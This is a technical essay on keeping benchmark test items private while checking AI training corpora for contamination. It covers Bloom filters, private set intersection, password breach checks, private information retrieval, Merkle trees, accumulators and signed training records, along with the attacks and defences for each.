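Qin and colleagues avoid the leak with private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to look up a record without showing the server which one. Checking 100 transactions from the past week took up to 33.5 MB of data and nearly five minutes, compared with 12.9 MB for the Bloom filter method.

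### Reissuing a filter after a benchmark revision

Most items usually stay in a benchmark when it is revised. If the evaluator builds each new filter with new hash functions, a lab can intersect the filters as Nick describes.

The sparse filter from the previous section stores non-overlapping 13-grams at a false positive rate of 10^-3. For predictable text, a lab that knows one stored 13-gram needs about 67 million guesses to cover the next. About 67,000 wrong guesses would pass one filter, 67 would pass two, and fewer than one would pass three. The filter was safe for one release partly because it held too little information to identify a question, but each new release adds more.

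Keeping the same hash functions and array size prevents most of this, because an unchanged n-gram always sets the same bits. But the lab can then compare the two arrays. A string that matches only the new filter cannot have been in the old test, so it may well come from a new item, while a match in only the old filter suggests a withdrawn item.

Issuing a separate filter for new items is safer than changing the old one. Nick suggests the same for wallets, with no key in more than one filter. The evaluator should also send every lab the same filter, since labs could pool different versions. The evaluator could include items for future revisions in the first filter, but that exposes them early. BitcoinJ's filters had this problem because they contained keys for addresses the owner hadn't used yet.

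### When the evaluator keeps the filter

Suppose the evaluator keeps both the filter and a secret key, and the lab sends it queries. The lab can't test guesses offline, but it can choose each query based on earlier answers.

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, describe this situation as a game:

1. The adversary chooses the set of elements.
2. The defender builds a filter of the set, using random choices that the adversary can't see.
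3. The adversary makes up to t queries, seeing each answer before choosing the next.
4. The adversary names a string that is outside the set and that it hasn't queried. It wins if the filter returns yes.

A filter is resilient if no adversary can win with a probability noticeably above ε, the false positive rate.

If a Bloom filter's hash functions are public, someone who knows the items in it can find false positives without querying it. In the 16-bit example, anyone who knows the four n-grams of the Oslo sentence can compute the whole array, then search on their own computer for other strings whose positions all contain a 1, such as "the ship sank".

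Hiding the hash functions helps only if the adversary can't learn enough about them from the answers. Naor and Yogev proved that this protection requires cryptography. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) didn't exist, an efficient adversary could learn to find false positives in any filter that takes less space than a full list of its elements. The smaller the filter, the fewer queries the adversary would need. Cryptography is still necessary if the filter randomises its answers or changes after each query.

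Their defence is to scramble each string with a secret pseudorandom permutation before inserting or testing it. Without the key, nobody can distinguish the scrambled strings from random ones, so earlier answers don't help predict the next. The filter needs extra memory only for the key, and it runs about as fast as an ordinary one on modern processors, which have built-in encryption instructions.

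They also give a design that works against adversaries with unlimited computing power, but its memory grows with the number of queries. The 10^13 look-ups of a full corpus scan would require roughly a terabyte, ignoring constant factors.

### The bet-or-pass test

In the stricter bet-or-pass test, the adversary may decline to name a string. A correct bet pays 1/ε, a wrong one costs 1/(1 − ε), and a pass pays nothing. Betting at random breaks even on average:

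ε · 1/ε − (1 − ε) · 1/(1 − ε) = 0.

A filter fails the test if the adversary can expect a profit. Tirmazi settled an open question in 2025 by proving that a standard Bloom filter protected by a secret pseudorandom function fails in all practical cases. An earlier design by Naor and Oved, based on a different kind of hash table, passes.

An adversary can profit from chance differences between filters. The Oslo filter has six bits set to 1, but with other hash functions it could have had eight. Its false positive rate would then be 25%, well above the 15% the formula predicts. The adversary could bet if about a quarter of its queries returned yes, and pass otherwise.

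In a large filter, this advantage is tiny. With 88,000 n-grams and an ε of 10^-3, the actual false-positive rate typically differs from the predicted one by about 0.5% of its value. The proof settles a theoretical question, but it isn't a strong reason to reject keyed filters for contamination checks.

A simpler attack is to repeat a query already known to give a false positive. Naor and Yogev's game forbids repeated queries, but Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* that an adversary can use them to push the error rate towards 1. They proved that a filter can't prevent this within the usual amount of memory, even with feedback on which answers were wrong. Their design repairs each error by consulting extra data stored elsewhere.

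### Forcing errors and learning items

In all these games, the adversary chooses the set and tries to force an error. The elements therefore aren't secret, and the theorems don't show that a filter keeps test items private. An exact list of the items would pass all these tests because it has no false positives, yet it would confirm every correct guess.

An evaluator that keeps a small test set on its own server doesn't need to save space, so it can use an exact list and check any match against the original text. False positives triggered on purpose matter more when the lab lets others query a filter of its corpus. A rival could then look for questions that match by accident and use them to accuse the lab of contamination.

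The main risk to the evaluator comes from correct answers. Answers about single n-grams would let the lab rebuild the test, so the evaluator could give less detailed results, either naming the documents to delete or reporting only how many match.

### What a list of documents reveals

If 50 of the 1,000 items have each leaked into one document, a lab told which documents to delete receives a list of 50. A person or a language model could probably find the question in most of them.

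This does limited harm if the lab submits only its real training data. The 50 items were already in circulation, and the evaluator can retire them. However, if a document contains only part of an item, the lab gains a starting point for guessing the rest.

A dishonest lab could also mix invented text into the corpus to test guesses about the benchmark items. If the evaluator allows only one run, the lab can't use one answer to choose its next guess. At 4 bits per token, a billion guesses would cover only seven or eight tokens beyond a known opening. With repeated runs, the lab could start each run from the text it recovered in the previous one.

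### Finding one document from counts

A count reveals less each time, but the lab can repeat the check on parts of the corpus. Suppose one of 10^10 documents matches. The lab submits half of them. If the count is 1, the matching document is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half. The lab then splits the half that contains the match and repeats the check. It finds the document after about 33 runs, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion.

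The search takes little computation because each run covers half as many documents as the one before. Together, the runs process about as much text as a single full scan. If 50 documents matched, finding all of them would take about 1,400 runs.

Researchers have published this kind of attack on private set intersection (PSI) protocols, which let two parties compare sets without showing them to each other. Some of these protocols reveal only the size of the intersection. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of how much those sizes reveal about individual members.

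Their basic attack arranges the targets in a binary tree and checks one branch at a time. The attacker gets the count for the other branch by subtraction, without another run. The attack searches the branches with the highest share of members first and stops splitting a group when all or none of its elements match.

A second version of the attack takes into account that some kinds of element are more likely to be in the other party's set. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, it identified an average of 25.9 tokens belonging to infected patients in 135 runs, 1.5 times as many as the basic attack. Across three scenarios, the two attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average. A lab could do the same by starting with pages that look like exam questions. If it had narrowed the search to 1,000 pages, one of which matched, it would need ten runs.

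*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) adapts the attack for a limited number of runs. With few runs left, testing a small group can reveal more people's status than halving a large one. In the paper's example, three of eight people are members and the attacker has two runs, the first of which gives the total. Using the second run to test four people reveals the status of 0.57 people on average, while testing two reveals 0.93. Testing one person would do better than either, because it always reveals exactly one person's status.

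They also attacked protocols that return a sum of values along with the count, since a total may fit only one combination of members. A contamination check that counts documents has a similar weakness. A lab could submit one copy of document A, two of B and four of C, edited slightly so that they don't look like duplicates. From a count of 5, the lab would learn that A and C match and B doesn't. The evaluator can prevent this by counting the distinct test items found instead of the documents that contain them.

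### Limiting the number of runs

The query limit has to cover the whole life of the test set, because a daily limit only delays the search. Jiang and colleagues mention a service that allows 15 queries a day. At that rate, the 33-step search would take three days.

A limit on the total number of runs caps how much information can leak. A count between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, and picking out one document from 10^10 takes 33 bits. So ten runs can identify at most about three documents, unless the lab already has a good idea of where to look.

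The strictest version allows only one run, on a corpus the lab has committed to in advance, so the lab can't submit selected halves. But labs train new models regularly, and each new corpus needs its own check. If the lab adds one dataset and the count rises from 50 to 62, it learns, without trying to cheat, that the new dataset contains 12 test items that weren't in the corpus before.

### Thresholds and noise

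Some protocols return a count only if it exceeds a threshold, which stops a party from testing elements one at a time. Jiang and colleagues cite one such protocol from Apple. A lab could get around the threshold if it already knew some of the test items, for example from published samples. If the threshold were ten, the lab could submit ten known items with a suspect document, and it would get a count only if the document contained an eleventh.

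Random noise makes small differences in the count hard to detect. With a typical error of 10, the evaluator could still distinguish 50 leaked items from none, but a lab would have to average about 2,100 runs to tell a count of 0 from a count of 1 with 99% accuracy, or about 70,000 runs for the full search. So noise works well only if the number of runs is limited. Otherwise the lab can average it away, much as an attacker removes false positives by intersecting wallet filters. Jiang and colleagues also designed a statistical attack that updates its estimates after each run and is meant to keep working when the protocol adds noise.

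A page that contained the whole test would change the count by 1,000, which is too much for noise of this size to hide. The evaluator could cap how much any one document adds to the count, but the result would then understate a serious leak.

*The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) describes a way to add noise without changing the PSI protocol. The parties pad their sets with dummy elements, so the protocol no longer reveals the exact size of the intersection. The method assumes that both parties follow the rules, so a lab that left out its dummies could undo the protection.

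### Decoy items

The evaluator could add decoys to the test set, such as exam questions from public websites that are probably in the corpus. If 50 real items and 450 decoys match, only one in ten of the flagged documents contains a real item, by the same N/(N + F) formula as for wallets.

Decoys are less of a burden here than they were for wallets, where every false match used bandwidth. Deleting 450 extra documents from a corpus of 10 billion makes no practical difference. The evaluator would have to keep the same decoys through every revision, or the lab could identify them by comparing results. The decoys would also have to resemble the real items in subject and style.

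Decoys conceal the contents of the test, but they do little to stop a lab from using the list to cheat, because it could train on all 500 documents without knowing which were real.

### Sending the results only to the evaluator

If only the evaluator sees the results, the lab can't search by halving and doesn't learn which texts are test items. The evaluator can still re-score the model, but the lab can't remove the matching documents before training.

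The lab may also learn something from the published results. If the evaluator reports a score on "the 950 clean items" of a 1,000-item benchmark, the lab can tell that 50 items matched. The evaluator could avoid this by publishing only the rounded, corrected score.

The risk to the corpus also grows, because the evaluator can now carry out Guo and colleagues' attack by submitting other texts as test items. The lab would therefore want its own limit on runs and some assurance that the submitted items belong to the benchmark.

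A partial solution is to tell the lab which of its datasets contains the matches. With 100 datasets, naming one reveals less than 7 bits. This would be useful when most of the contamination comes from a few datasets, as it did for Olmo 3, because the lab could drop or replace them. Dropping a dataset would make little sense if the lab had to discard 100 million web pages to remove one question.

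## Password breach checks: matching without showing the query

An evaluator can keep a contamination check's results to itself, but that protects the test set only if the lab doesn't see the questions during the comparison. Services that check for breached passwords have dealt with a similar problem. They hold long lists of passwords exposed in data breaches, and a user wants to know whether a password is on the list without sending it to the service. The evaluator is like the user, and the lab, which has an index of its corpus, is like the service.

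### Sending part of a hash

Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a free service that checks passwords against known breaches. Hunt, in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, follows one check of the password "P@ssw0rd":

1. The user's software hashes the password with a standard function, SHA-1. The result has 40 hexadecimal characters and begins 21BD12DC1.
2. The software sends the service only the first five characters, 21BD1.
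3. The service returns the other 35 characters of every hash on its list that starts with 21BD1. In this case there are 788.
4. The software finds its own 35 characters among them, next to a count showing that the password has turned up 83,129 times.

Five hexadecimal characters are 20 bits, so the prefixes divide the list into about a million buckets. Each additional character would make the buckets 16 times smaller, which would shorten the replies but hide the password among fewer entries. Every reply is a fixed list, so content delivery networks can keep copies close to users, which makes the service cheap to run on a large scale. Hunt's *HIBP Mega Update*, from 2026, reports about 18 billion requests a month.

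The length of a reply can reveal which bucket was requested, even when the connection is encrypted. In *Pwned Passwords Padding (ft. Lava Lamps and Workers)*, Ali compares two buckets of 17,022 and 25,118 bytes. The remedy was to add random entries so that each padded reply contains between 800 and 1,000 entries.

This design does little to protect the service's list. A user receives hundreds of hashes of other people's passwords and can try to guess those passwords offline. This is a minor problem here because the list is public, and Hunt notes in *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI* that many organisations download all of it. A lab would need to protect its training corpus better.

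### What a prefix gives away

Hunt also offers a prefix search for email addresses and argues that the six characters it uses reveal "absolutely nothing useful", since the other 34 characters of the hash remain unknown. But he is counting possible hashes, and people's passwords and addresses are far from random. An attacker can hash a list of likely passwords and discard those with the wrong prefix. With a million buckets, ten guesses can then be as effective as up to ten million guesses made without the prefix.

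In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) measured the effect using 1.3 billion leaked username-password pairs. They simulated an attacker who has taken over the checking service and tries to log in to a user's account on another website. The table shows the share of accounts the attacker got into when the user had no earlier leaked password.

| What the attacker knows | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
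|---|---|---|---|
| Username only | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Username and 16-bit prefix | 17.9% | 33.4% | 59.7% |
| Username and 20-bit prefix | 32.9% | 49.5% | 71.1% |
| Username and smoothed bucket | 0.7% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

The simulation assumes that the attacker can link each query to a username, which may be difficult when a website sends queries for many users at once.

The last row shows Li and colleagues' remedy, which copies popular passwords into many buckets so that the bucket number no longer singles them out. A query then takes 558 KB instead of 32 KB. A service that stores usernames can do better by choosing the bucket from a hash of the username alone, which reveals nothing about the password if the username and password are unrelated.

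Neither remedy helps with benchmark items. An n-gram has no part that is less sensitive than the rest, as a username is less sensitive than a password, and the main danger comes from many linked queries rather than from a few popular n-grams.

### Prefixes of benchmark items

Suppose a lab offered the same kind of service for its corpus. Cutting 10^13 tokens into non-overlapping 13-grams, as in a Data Portrait, would give roughly 10^12 tiles. About 950,000 of them would share any given 20-bit hash prefix, so a single query would reveal little about which n-gram was being checked.

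The evaluator, however, has 1,000 items with 88 overlapping 13-grams each. If the 88,000 prefixes arrive in order, the lab can use each one to check a guess at the next token, and a wrong guess has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The prefixes are then as revealing as a Bloom filter with an error rate of 10^-6, which would let a lab that knew an item's opening rebuild the rest in about ten seconds.

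Shuffling the queries makes it harder for the lab to rebuild items, but the lab can still confirm almost any correct guess. The 88,000 prefixes cover about 8% of the buckets, so the lab can use them as a filter with a false positive rate of about 8%. A wrong guess at a complete item would pass only if all 88 of its prefixes fell in those buckets, which has a probability of about 10^-96.

The lab can also run its own corpus through the list. If it requires 12 matches in a row, it can expect about one false alarm per 10^13 positions and will find every passage that shares 24 consecutive tokens with an item. The lab could then work out most of the result that the evaluator meant to keep private.

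Changing the prefix length doesn't solve the problem. With 16 bits, the queries would touch about three-quarters of the buckets, so the evaluator would have to download most of the index. With 24 bits, the lab would learn 7.6 bits about each n-gram even after shuffling, more than the roughly 4 bits carried by a token of ordinary text. At 20 bits, the download is already about 300 GB if the lab sends 30 further bits of each hash to keep accidental matches to one in a thousand.

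Repeated checks would reveal more. Li and colleagues point out that when a user stops querying a bucket, the service may infer that the user's password in that bucket has leaked. An evaluator who retired a leaked item and stopped sending its 88 prefixes would give the lab the same kind of clue.

### Keying a hidden query

In 2019, Google released Password Checkup, a browser extension that checks a username and password together against more than 4 billion leaked pairs. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019) describe how it works in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*. The server stores only keyed hashes of the leaked pairs. To check a pair, the user needs its keyed hash. Computing that hash requires the server's secret key, so the server has to apply the key without seeing the pair.

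The method relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. A toy version, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, shows the steps:

1. The server's key is 5. One leaked pair hashes to 3, so the server stores 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13.
2. A user with the same pair also gets 3. The user picks a random secret, 4, and sends 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12. This is called blinding.
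3. The server raises 12 to its key, 5, and gets 18. It returns 18 along with a bucket of stored values.
4. The user raises 18 to the power 3, which cancels the earlier power of 4 because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic. The result is 13. It is in the bucket, so the pair has leaked.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secrets, so the real system uses points on an elliptic curve and a 224-bit key. The blinded value looks random to the server, and only the user learns the result. The user can't test another guess without querying the server again.

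The first hash, before blinding, is deliberately slow and needs 256 MB of memory, which makes mass guessing harder. The server divides the list into buckets by the first 16 bits of this hash to avoid sending all of it, and the user has to reveal those bits. The first version therefore still leaked information through the prefix despite the blinding, and Thomas and colleagues said they planned to switch to a prefix based on the username alone.

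Nearly 670,000 people installed the extension in the first month, and 1.5% of the 21 million logins it checked used a leaked username and password. The median check took 8.5 seconds, about half of it spent on the slow hash. A thousand queries cost Google about $0.19, 94% of it for sending data. Hiding the query in a bucket twice as large would nearly double the cost.

### A small test set against a huge index

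Password Checkup is a form of private set intersection in which one party's set is very small and the other's is very large. The basic protocol needs no prefixes. The server sends its entire keyed list once, then applies its key to each of the client's blinded elements. Li and colleagues ruled this out for passwords because every user would have to download the list, which would be too large even as a Bloom filter. The list's size is less of a problem for an evaluator making a single check, because the lab can send the list on a hard drive.

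For a benchmark, the lab would compute a keyed hash of each of its 10^12 tiles and store the results in a Bloom filter. At a false positive rate of 10^-3, the filter takes 1.8 TB. The evaluator can't test text against the filter without the key, so it sends the lab 88,000 blinded n-grams, the lab applies the key, and the evaluator looks up the results on its own computer. As with an ordinary corpus filter, requiring two hits 13 tokens apart removes nearly all false positives.

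This is the joint computation that keyed filters need, in which the lab never sees the items and the evaluator never gets the key. The lab can also refuse requests beyond an agreed limit, which replaces unlimited offline guessing with a fixed number of guesses.

The computing time and traffic can only be estimated, since no one has published a trial. Li and colleagues' JavaScript server took 6 ms to apply its key once, so keying 10^12 tiles would take 190 core-years. If optimised code takes 0.1 ms per tile, the job would take about a day on 1,000 cores. The 88,000 queries would take nine minutes on one core at 6 ms each and need about 5 MB of traffic, counting both directions.

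The lab would have to leave out the slow hash, because hashing the whole index would take 22,000 core-years at the 0.7 seconds per hash that Thomas and colleagues give for fast code. It would have to rely on the limit on requests to slow down guessing instead.

If the lab's key ever leaks, even after the check, the evaluator's copy becomes an ordinary Data Portrait, which can be queried with any number of guesses.

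### Private information retrieval

To avoid handing over a copy, the lab can keep the filter and let the evaluator look things up by private information retrieval (PIR), which hides from a server which record a client fetches. *IM-PIR* gives a small example, a database containing 2, 6, 7 and 5. To fetch the third record, the client sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 with every entry encrypted. The server multiplies each record by the matching entry and adds up the results:

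2·0 + 6·0 + 7·1 + 5·0 = 7.

The encryption allows these operations without revealing the numbers, so the server returns an encrypted 7 that only the client can read. *IM-PIR* (2025) explains that the server has to process the entire database for every query, because skipping a record would reveal that the client didn't want it. Some schemes instead put copies of the database on several servers that must not collude, but a lab is unlikely to give other organisations copies of its index.

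Processing the entire 1.8 TB filter for each of 88,000 queries would mean reading 158 petabytes. In *ZipPIR*, Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum (2026) report a speed of 3 GB per second on a 1 GB database. At that speed, the job would take a single machine 1.7 years.

Splitting the filter greatly reduces the computation needed. The lab can divide the filter by hash into 1,800 sections of 1 GB, each made up of 32 KB records that are themselves small Bloom filters. On average, 49 of the evaluator's queries fall in each section. If the evaluator always sends 90 to every section, adding dummy queries as needed, the lab can't tell how many real queries each section receives. The chance that any section needs more than 90 is well below one in a thousand. The check then takes 162,000 queries, each over a 1 GB section, or about 15 hours on one machine.

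The faster alternatives that Mahdavi and colleagues list shift work to the client. SimplePIR reads 10 GB per second, but the client has to store 128 MB of helper data for each 1 GB database, or 230 GB for all 1,800 sections. Piano reaches an effective 126 GB per second, but it first streams the whole database to the client, which defeats the purpose here. ZipPIR avoids both problems by having the server prepare about 120 KB for each query while idle. That would add 19 GB of storage for the lab and some computing time not included in the 15 hours.

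Answering many queries in one pass could reduce the time further. *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) does this with the matrix units built into recent server processors. On a 1 GB database of 32 KB records, the same layout as above, batching raised throughput by up to 27.9 times. A similar gain would shorten the check to about half an hour. *IVE* (2025) reports a 79-fold gain from batching on a 1 TB database, but with 16 systems built around a proposed chip.

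The table compares the three methods for 88,000 queries against 10^12 tiles. All the figures are rough estimates, and those in the last column are extrapolated from tests on much smaller databases.

| | Hash prefixes | Keyed filter sent to evaluator | Keyed filter read by PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's preparation | Hash and sort the tiles | About a day on 1,000 cores | About a day on 1,000 cores |
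| Lab's storage | 3.8 TB | 1.8 TB | 1.8 TB in memory, plus 19 GB |
| Evaluator's storage | 300 GB | 1.8 TB | Little |
| Data sent | 300 GB | 1.8 TB once, then 5 MB per check | At least 26 GB per check |
| Lab's computation per check | Little | 9 minutes on one core | About 15 machine-hours |
| What the lab learns | 88,000 prefixes | Number of queries | Number of queries |

Sending the keyed filter is simplest for a lab that trusts itself to keep a key secret. Private information retrieval (PIR) uses more resources for each check, but the evaluator ends up with only about 0.3% of the filter.

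No published work appears to use PSI to check a benchmark against training data. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) lists encrypted test files and *TRUCE* as encryption methods, but neither searches the corpus. The closest work on training data may be *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024), which looks for duplicates among the datasets of parties training a model together. The main obstacle may be that a lab has little to gain from a check whose result it doesn't see and can't control. If the estimates above are roughly right, the resources required are a smaller obstacle.

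### Who gets the result, and who can cheat

In these protocols, the evaluator should receive the result. If the evaluator held the key and the lab sent the queries instead, the lab would have to send one for each of its 10^13 corpus positions, which would take about 290 TB of traffic in each direction. The test set would also be easy to steal, because the evaluator couldn't distinguish a blinded piece of the corpus from a blinded guess at an item.

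The lab faces the same problem when the evaluator sends the queries. PSI limits what each side learns from the other's input, but it doesn't check that the input is genuine. An evaluator could replace the test items with passages from novels, private letters or a competitor's dataset. Because the evaluator doesn't know where the tiles begin, it needs 13 successive queries to be sure of finding a passage, but an allowance of 88,000 queries would cover about 6,800 passages. The lab could ask a third party to inspect the test set beforehand and confirm that the evaluator submits nothing else. Returning only a count would help less, since an evaluator allowed repeated runs could still work out which passages matched.

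A dishonest lab can make items look clean by applying the wrong key to some requests, because the results then won't match anything in the filter. The evaluator can catch this by mixing in control n-grams that should be in the corpus, as it would when testing a published filter. Because the requests are blinded, the lab can't tell these controls from the test items. If the lab spoiled a tenth of its replies, about 20 out of 200 controls would fail.

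Like a published filter, the keyed index may still leave out contaminated documents, which the controls wouldn't reveal.

### Near matches

Both password services find only exact matches. *Might I Get Pwned* (2021) gives the example of a user who adds "7" to the end of the leaked password "yhTgi456" and gets no warning. The paper extends private checking to similar passwords. One way is to store likely variants of each leaked password, so that an exact comparison can find them.

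Passwords suit this approach because they are short and people change them in predictable ways. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 13-gram has 1.3 million single-token variants. Trying only ten likely replacements at each position would reduce this to 130 variants per 13-gram, but the evaluator would still need 11 million queries in total. The lab could process them in under a day, but it would have to allow the evaluator 130 times as many guesses about its corpus.

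Another approach, described by Berardi, Callegati and colleagues (2020) in *Password similarity using probabilistic data structures*, puts pairs of characters from each password into a Bloom filter and measures how far two filters overlap. They describe an "anagram attack" on their own design. There are only 9,025 possible pairs, so an attacker who knows the hash functions can test them all almost instantly and then rearrange the ones that match. If the filter holds "pa", "ss", "wo" and "rd", there are only 24 orders to try, leaving aside any false positives. They suggest protecting the hash functions with a secret key, but leave the security of this to future work.

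Matching fragments and variants doesn't detect paraphrases, because that requires comparing meaning. The arithmetic behind PIR can handle part of this comparison, because the similarity of two embedding vectors is also a sum of products. The evaluator could encrypt an item's vector, and the lab could compute its similarity to every passage without learning what the item was about. As a rough estimate, vectors for 10^10 passages, with 1,000 one-byte numbers each, would take up 10 TB. Comparing them with 1,000 items at 3 GB per second would take one machine about 39 days, or less with batching.

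The replies are a bigger problem. At four bytes per encrypted score, the lab would have to return 40 GB for each item, and the evaluator would learn a good deal about the corpus from the scores. Returning only the closest passages would solve both problems, but finding them among encrypted scores requires much more complicated computation.

A language model would then have to judge which candidates were true duplicates. *TRUCE* tested Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, with cryptography hiding each side's data from the other. Each test item took 12.3 seconds and about 39 GB of network traffic, compared with 0.05 seconds normally. At that rate, judging 100 candidates for each of 1,000 items would take two weeks and 3.9 petabytes of traffic. In protected hardware, the same model ran about 1% slower than normal. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses such hardware to keep both the model and the test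 items secret.

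## Training Witnesses and accumulators: tying the check to the corpus actually used

Private matching hides the test items from the lab, but it doesn't stop the lab from indexing a cleaner corpus than the one it trained on. To rule this out, the lab has to fix its declared corpus in advance, so that it can't edit the corpus once it knows the questions or give two evaluators different answers. It also has to show that it trained the model on that corpus and nothing else. Cryptographers have long known how to do the first, but the second is much harder.

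### Committing to a corpus with a Merkle tree

A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without showing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a commitment to be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to two different values.

A Merkle tree commits to a whole list with a single value, called the root. For the four five-letter tiles of the Oslo sentence, "atrai", "nleav", "esosl" and "oatno", the lab hashes each tile, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pair hashes together to get the root, which it publishes. To prove that "esosl" is on the list, the lab sends the hash of "oatno" and the pair hash of the other two tiles. The evaluator hashes "esosl", combines it with those two values and checks that the result equals the root. For 10^12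 tiles, a proof needs about 40 hashes, or 1.3 kB.

A lab can't use a plain Merkle tree to prove that a tile is absent, because the tile could be anywhere in the list. A sparse Merkle tree gives every possible tile a fixed leaf, found by reading the tile's hash as a series of left and right turns. The lab proves absence by showing that the tile's leaf is empty. Nearly all of the tree is empty and takes up no storage, so the proofs stay about the same size.

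### The RSA accumulator

An accumulator compresses a set into one number, and its proofs stay short no matter how large the set is. The best-known kind uses arithmetic modulo N, where N is the product of two large secret primes, as in RSA encryption. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2002) showed how to add and remove elements efficiently, and Li, Li and Xue (2007) added proofs that an element is not in the set.

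The lab maps each element to a prime number and multiplies the primes together to get u. It then publishes A = g^u modulo N, where g is a public base. To prove that the element with prime x is in the set, the lab sends w = g^(u/x), and the evaluator checks that w^x = A.

If x is not in the set, it shares no factor with u, so there are whole numbers a and b for which

a·u + b·x = 1.

The lab sends a and d = g^(−b), and the evaluator checks that A^a = d^x · g. A toy version with N = 253 and g = 4 shows the steps:

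1. The corpus contains two tiles, which map to 3 and 7. Their product is 21, and 4^21 leaves a remainder of 213, so A = 213.
2. The evaluator asks about a tile that maps to 5. Since 1·21 − 4·5 = 1, the lab has a = 1 and b = −4.
3. The lab sends a = 1 and d = 4^4 = 256, which leaves 3.
4. The evaluator computes 3^5 · 4 = 972, which leaves 213. This equals A, so the tile is not in the set.

The lab can't honestly do the same for 3, which is in the set, because 21a + 3b is always a multiple of 3 and so never equals 1. But if the lab knows that 253 = 11 × 23, it can calculate that the powers of 4 repeat every 55 steps. Then 21a + 3b only has to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 55, and a = 1 and b = 30 satisfy that. The forged proof is a = 1 and d = 133, and it passes because 133^3 · 4 also leaves 213 when divided by 253.

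The lab must therefore never learn the factors of N. Either an outside party has to generate N and destroy the factors, or the lab has to use a different mathematical group whose size nobody knows. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch (2019) discuss such groups and show how to combine the proofs for many elements into one short proof, which would suit an evaluator with 88,000 n-grams to check.

### Accumulating ten trillion n-grams

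To prove that an n-gram is absent from the corpus, the lab must first add every n-gram in the corpus to the accumulator. With 256-bit primes, adding one element takes about 256 squarings modulo N. At a microsecond per squaring, adding 10^13 n-grams would take 81 years. Extra processors wouldn't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before.

The lab could instead divide the n-grams by hash among 10,000 separate accumulators, each with its own processor core. Each accumulator would take about three days to compute, plus another three to find the primes if each prime takes a quarter of a millisecond. Answering the evaluator would take roughly three more days on the same cores, since b is about as long as u.

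A sparse Merkle tree for the same n-grams needs about 2 × 10^13 hashes. Computing them at 0.1 microseconds each would take three weeks on one core, although the lab would also have to sort and store 320 TB of hashes. The proofs for 88,000 n-grams would total about 120 MB, which an evaluator can easily download. The Merkle tree is the better choice for a single large check, while accumulators are more useful where many parties have to store or pass on the proofs, as on a blockchain. Storing only non-overlapping tiles would reduce the work for either method by a factor of 13.

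### Zero-knowledge sets

Merkle proofs leak a little about the corpus. Each proof includes hashes of neighbouring parts of the tree, and if a neighbour is a single tile, the evaluator can test guesses against its hash. The number of non-empty neighbours also shows roughly how large the corpus is.

Micali, Rabin and Kilian (2003) removed both leaks with zero-knowledge sets. Their tree marks an empty branch with a commitment that the lab can extend later, when someone asks about an element in that branch. Empty and occupied branches look the same to a verifier. Each proof reveals whether one element is in the set and nothing else, not even the size of the set.

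This requires public-key calculations, whereas a Merkle tree uses fast hashes. If each tile needs two commitments at each of 256 levels, and each commitment takes 0.1 ms, 10^12 tiles would take about 1,600 core-years.

With any of these structures, the evaluator has to reveal the n-gram to get a proof about it, unless it fetches the proof by private information retrieval. The structures also don't show that the committed set came from the corpus used in training. A lab could train on the original corpus, commit to a cleaned copy, and give correct proofs about that copy.

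### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that ties the data to the model by recording the training run as it happens. Training is a long series of updates. Each update starts with the model's parameters, a batch of data and the state of the optimiser, which includes running averages from earlier updates, and produces new parameters and a new state. The system records each update as follows:

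1. It stores fingerprints of the parameters and the optimiser state, along with hashes of the batch.
2. The lab runs the update, and the system stores fingerprints of the results.
3. The system decides at random whether to check the update. The draw depends on a hash of everything stored so far, so the lab can't know the outcome before it has committed to the results.
4. If the draw selects the update, the system runs it again using the declared batch and the declared training code, and compares the results. In the main tests, this happened for 1% of updates.

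Each record contains a hash of the previous record and a signature from a single-use key. The lab therefore can't remove or rewrite a record without breaking the chain. The fingerprints at the start of each update must also match those at the end of the previous update, so the lab can't add extra training between records.

If a lab trains on a test item and declares it, the item's hashes appear in the record, where the evaluator can find them. If the lab leaves the item out of the declared batch, the update is invalid and a replay may expose the omission.

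### Fingerprinting the parameters

After every update, the system multiplies each row of the model's weights by a few fixed random vectors and hashes the results, because saving a full copy of the model each time would be far too slow. With the single vector (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), for example, the row 3, 3, 6 becomes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Changing any one weight changes this result, but changes to several weights can cancel out, as when the first weight rises by 2 and the second falls by 1.

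With *l* vectors, a change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the same row. A cheating lab therefore can't confine its changes to one or two weights, so spot checks of individual weights are more likely to find the changes.

If a model's weights are public, a verifier can compute the same fingerprint from them and look it up in the record. For a model available only through an API, the evaluator would need access to the weights or have to trust someone who has it. Otherwise, the lab could record one training run and sell a model from another.

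### Testing a fragment against the record

The system stores a rolling hash for every run of L tokens in a batch, where L is fixed in advance. It treats the tokens as the digits of a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. In a toy version with base 10, prime 97 and L = 3, the tokens 4, 7, 2 become 472, which leaves a remainder of 84. The next window, 7, 2, 5, becomes 725, which leaves 46. The system can compute each hash quickly from the previous one.

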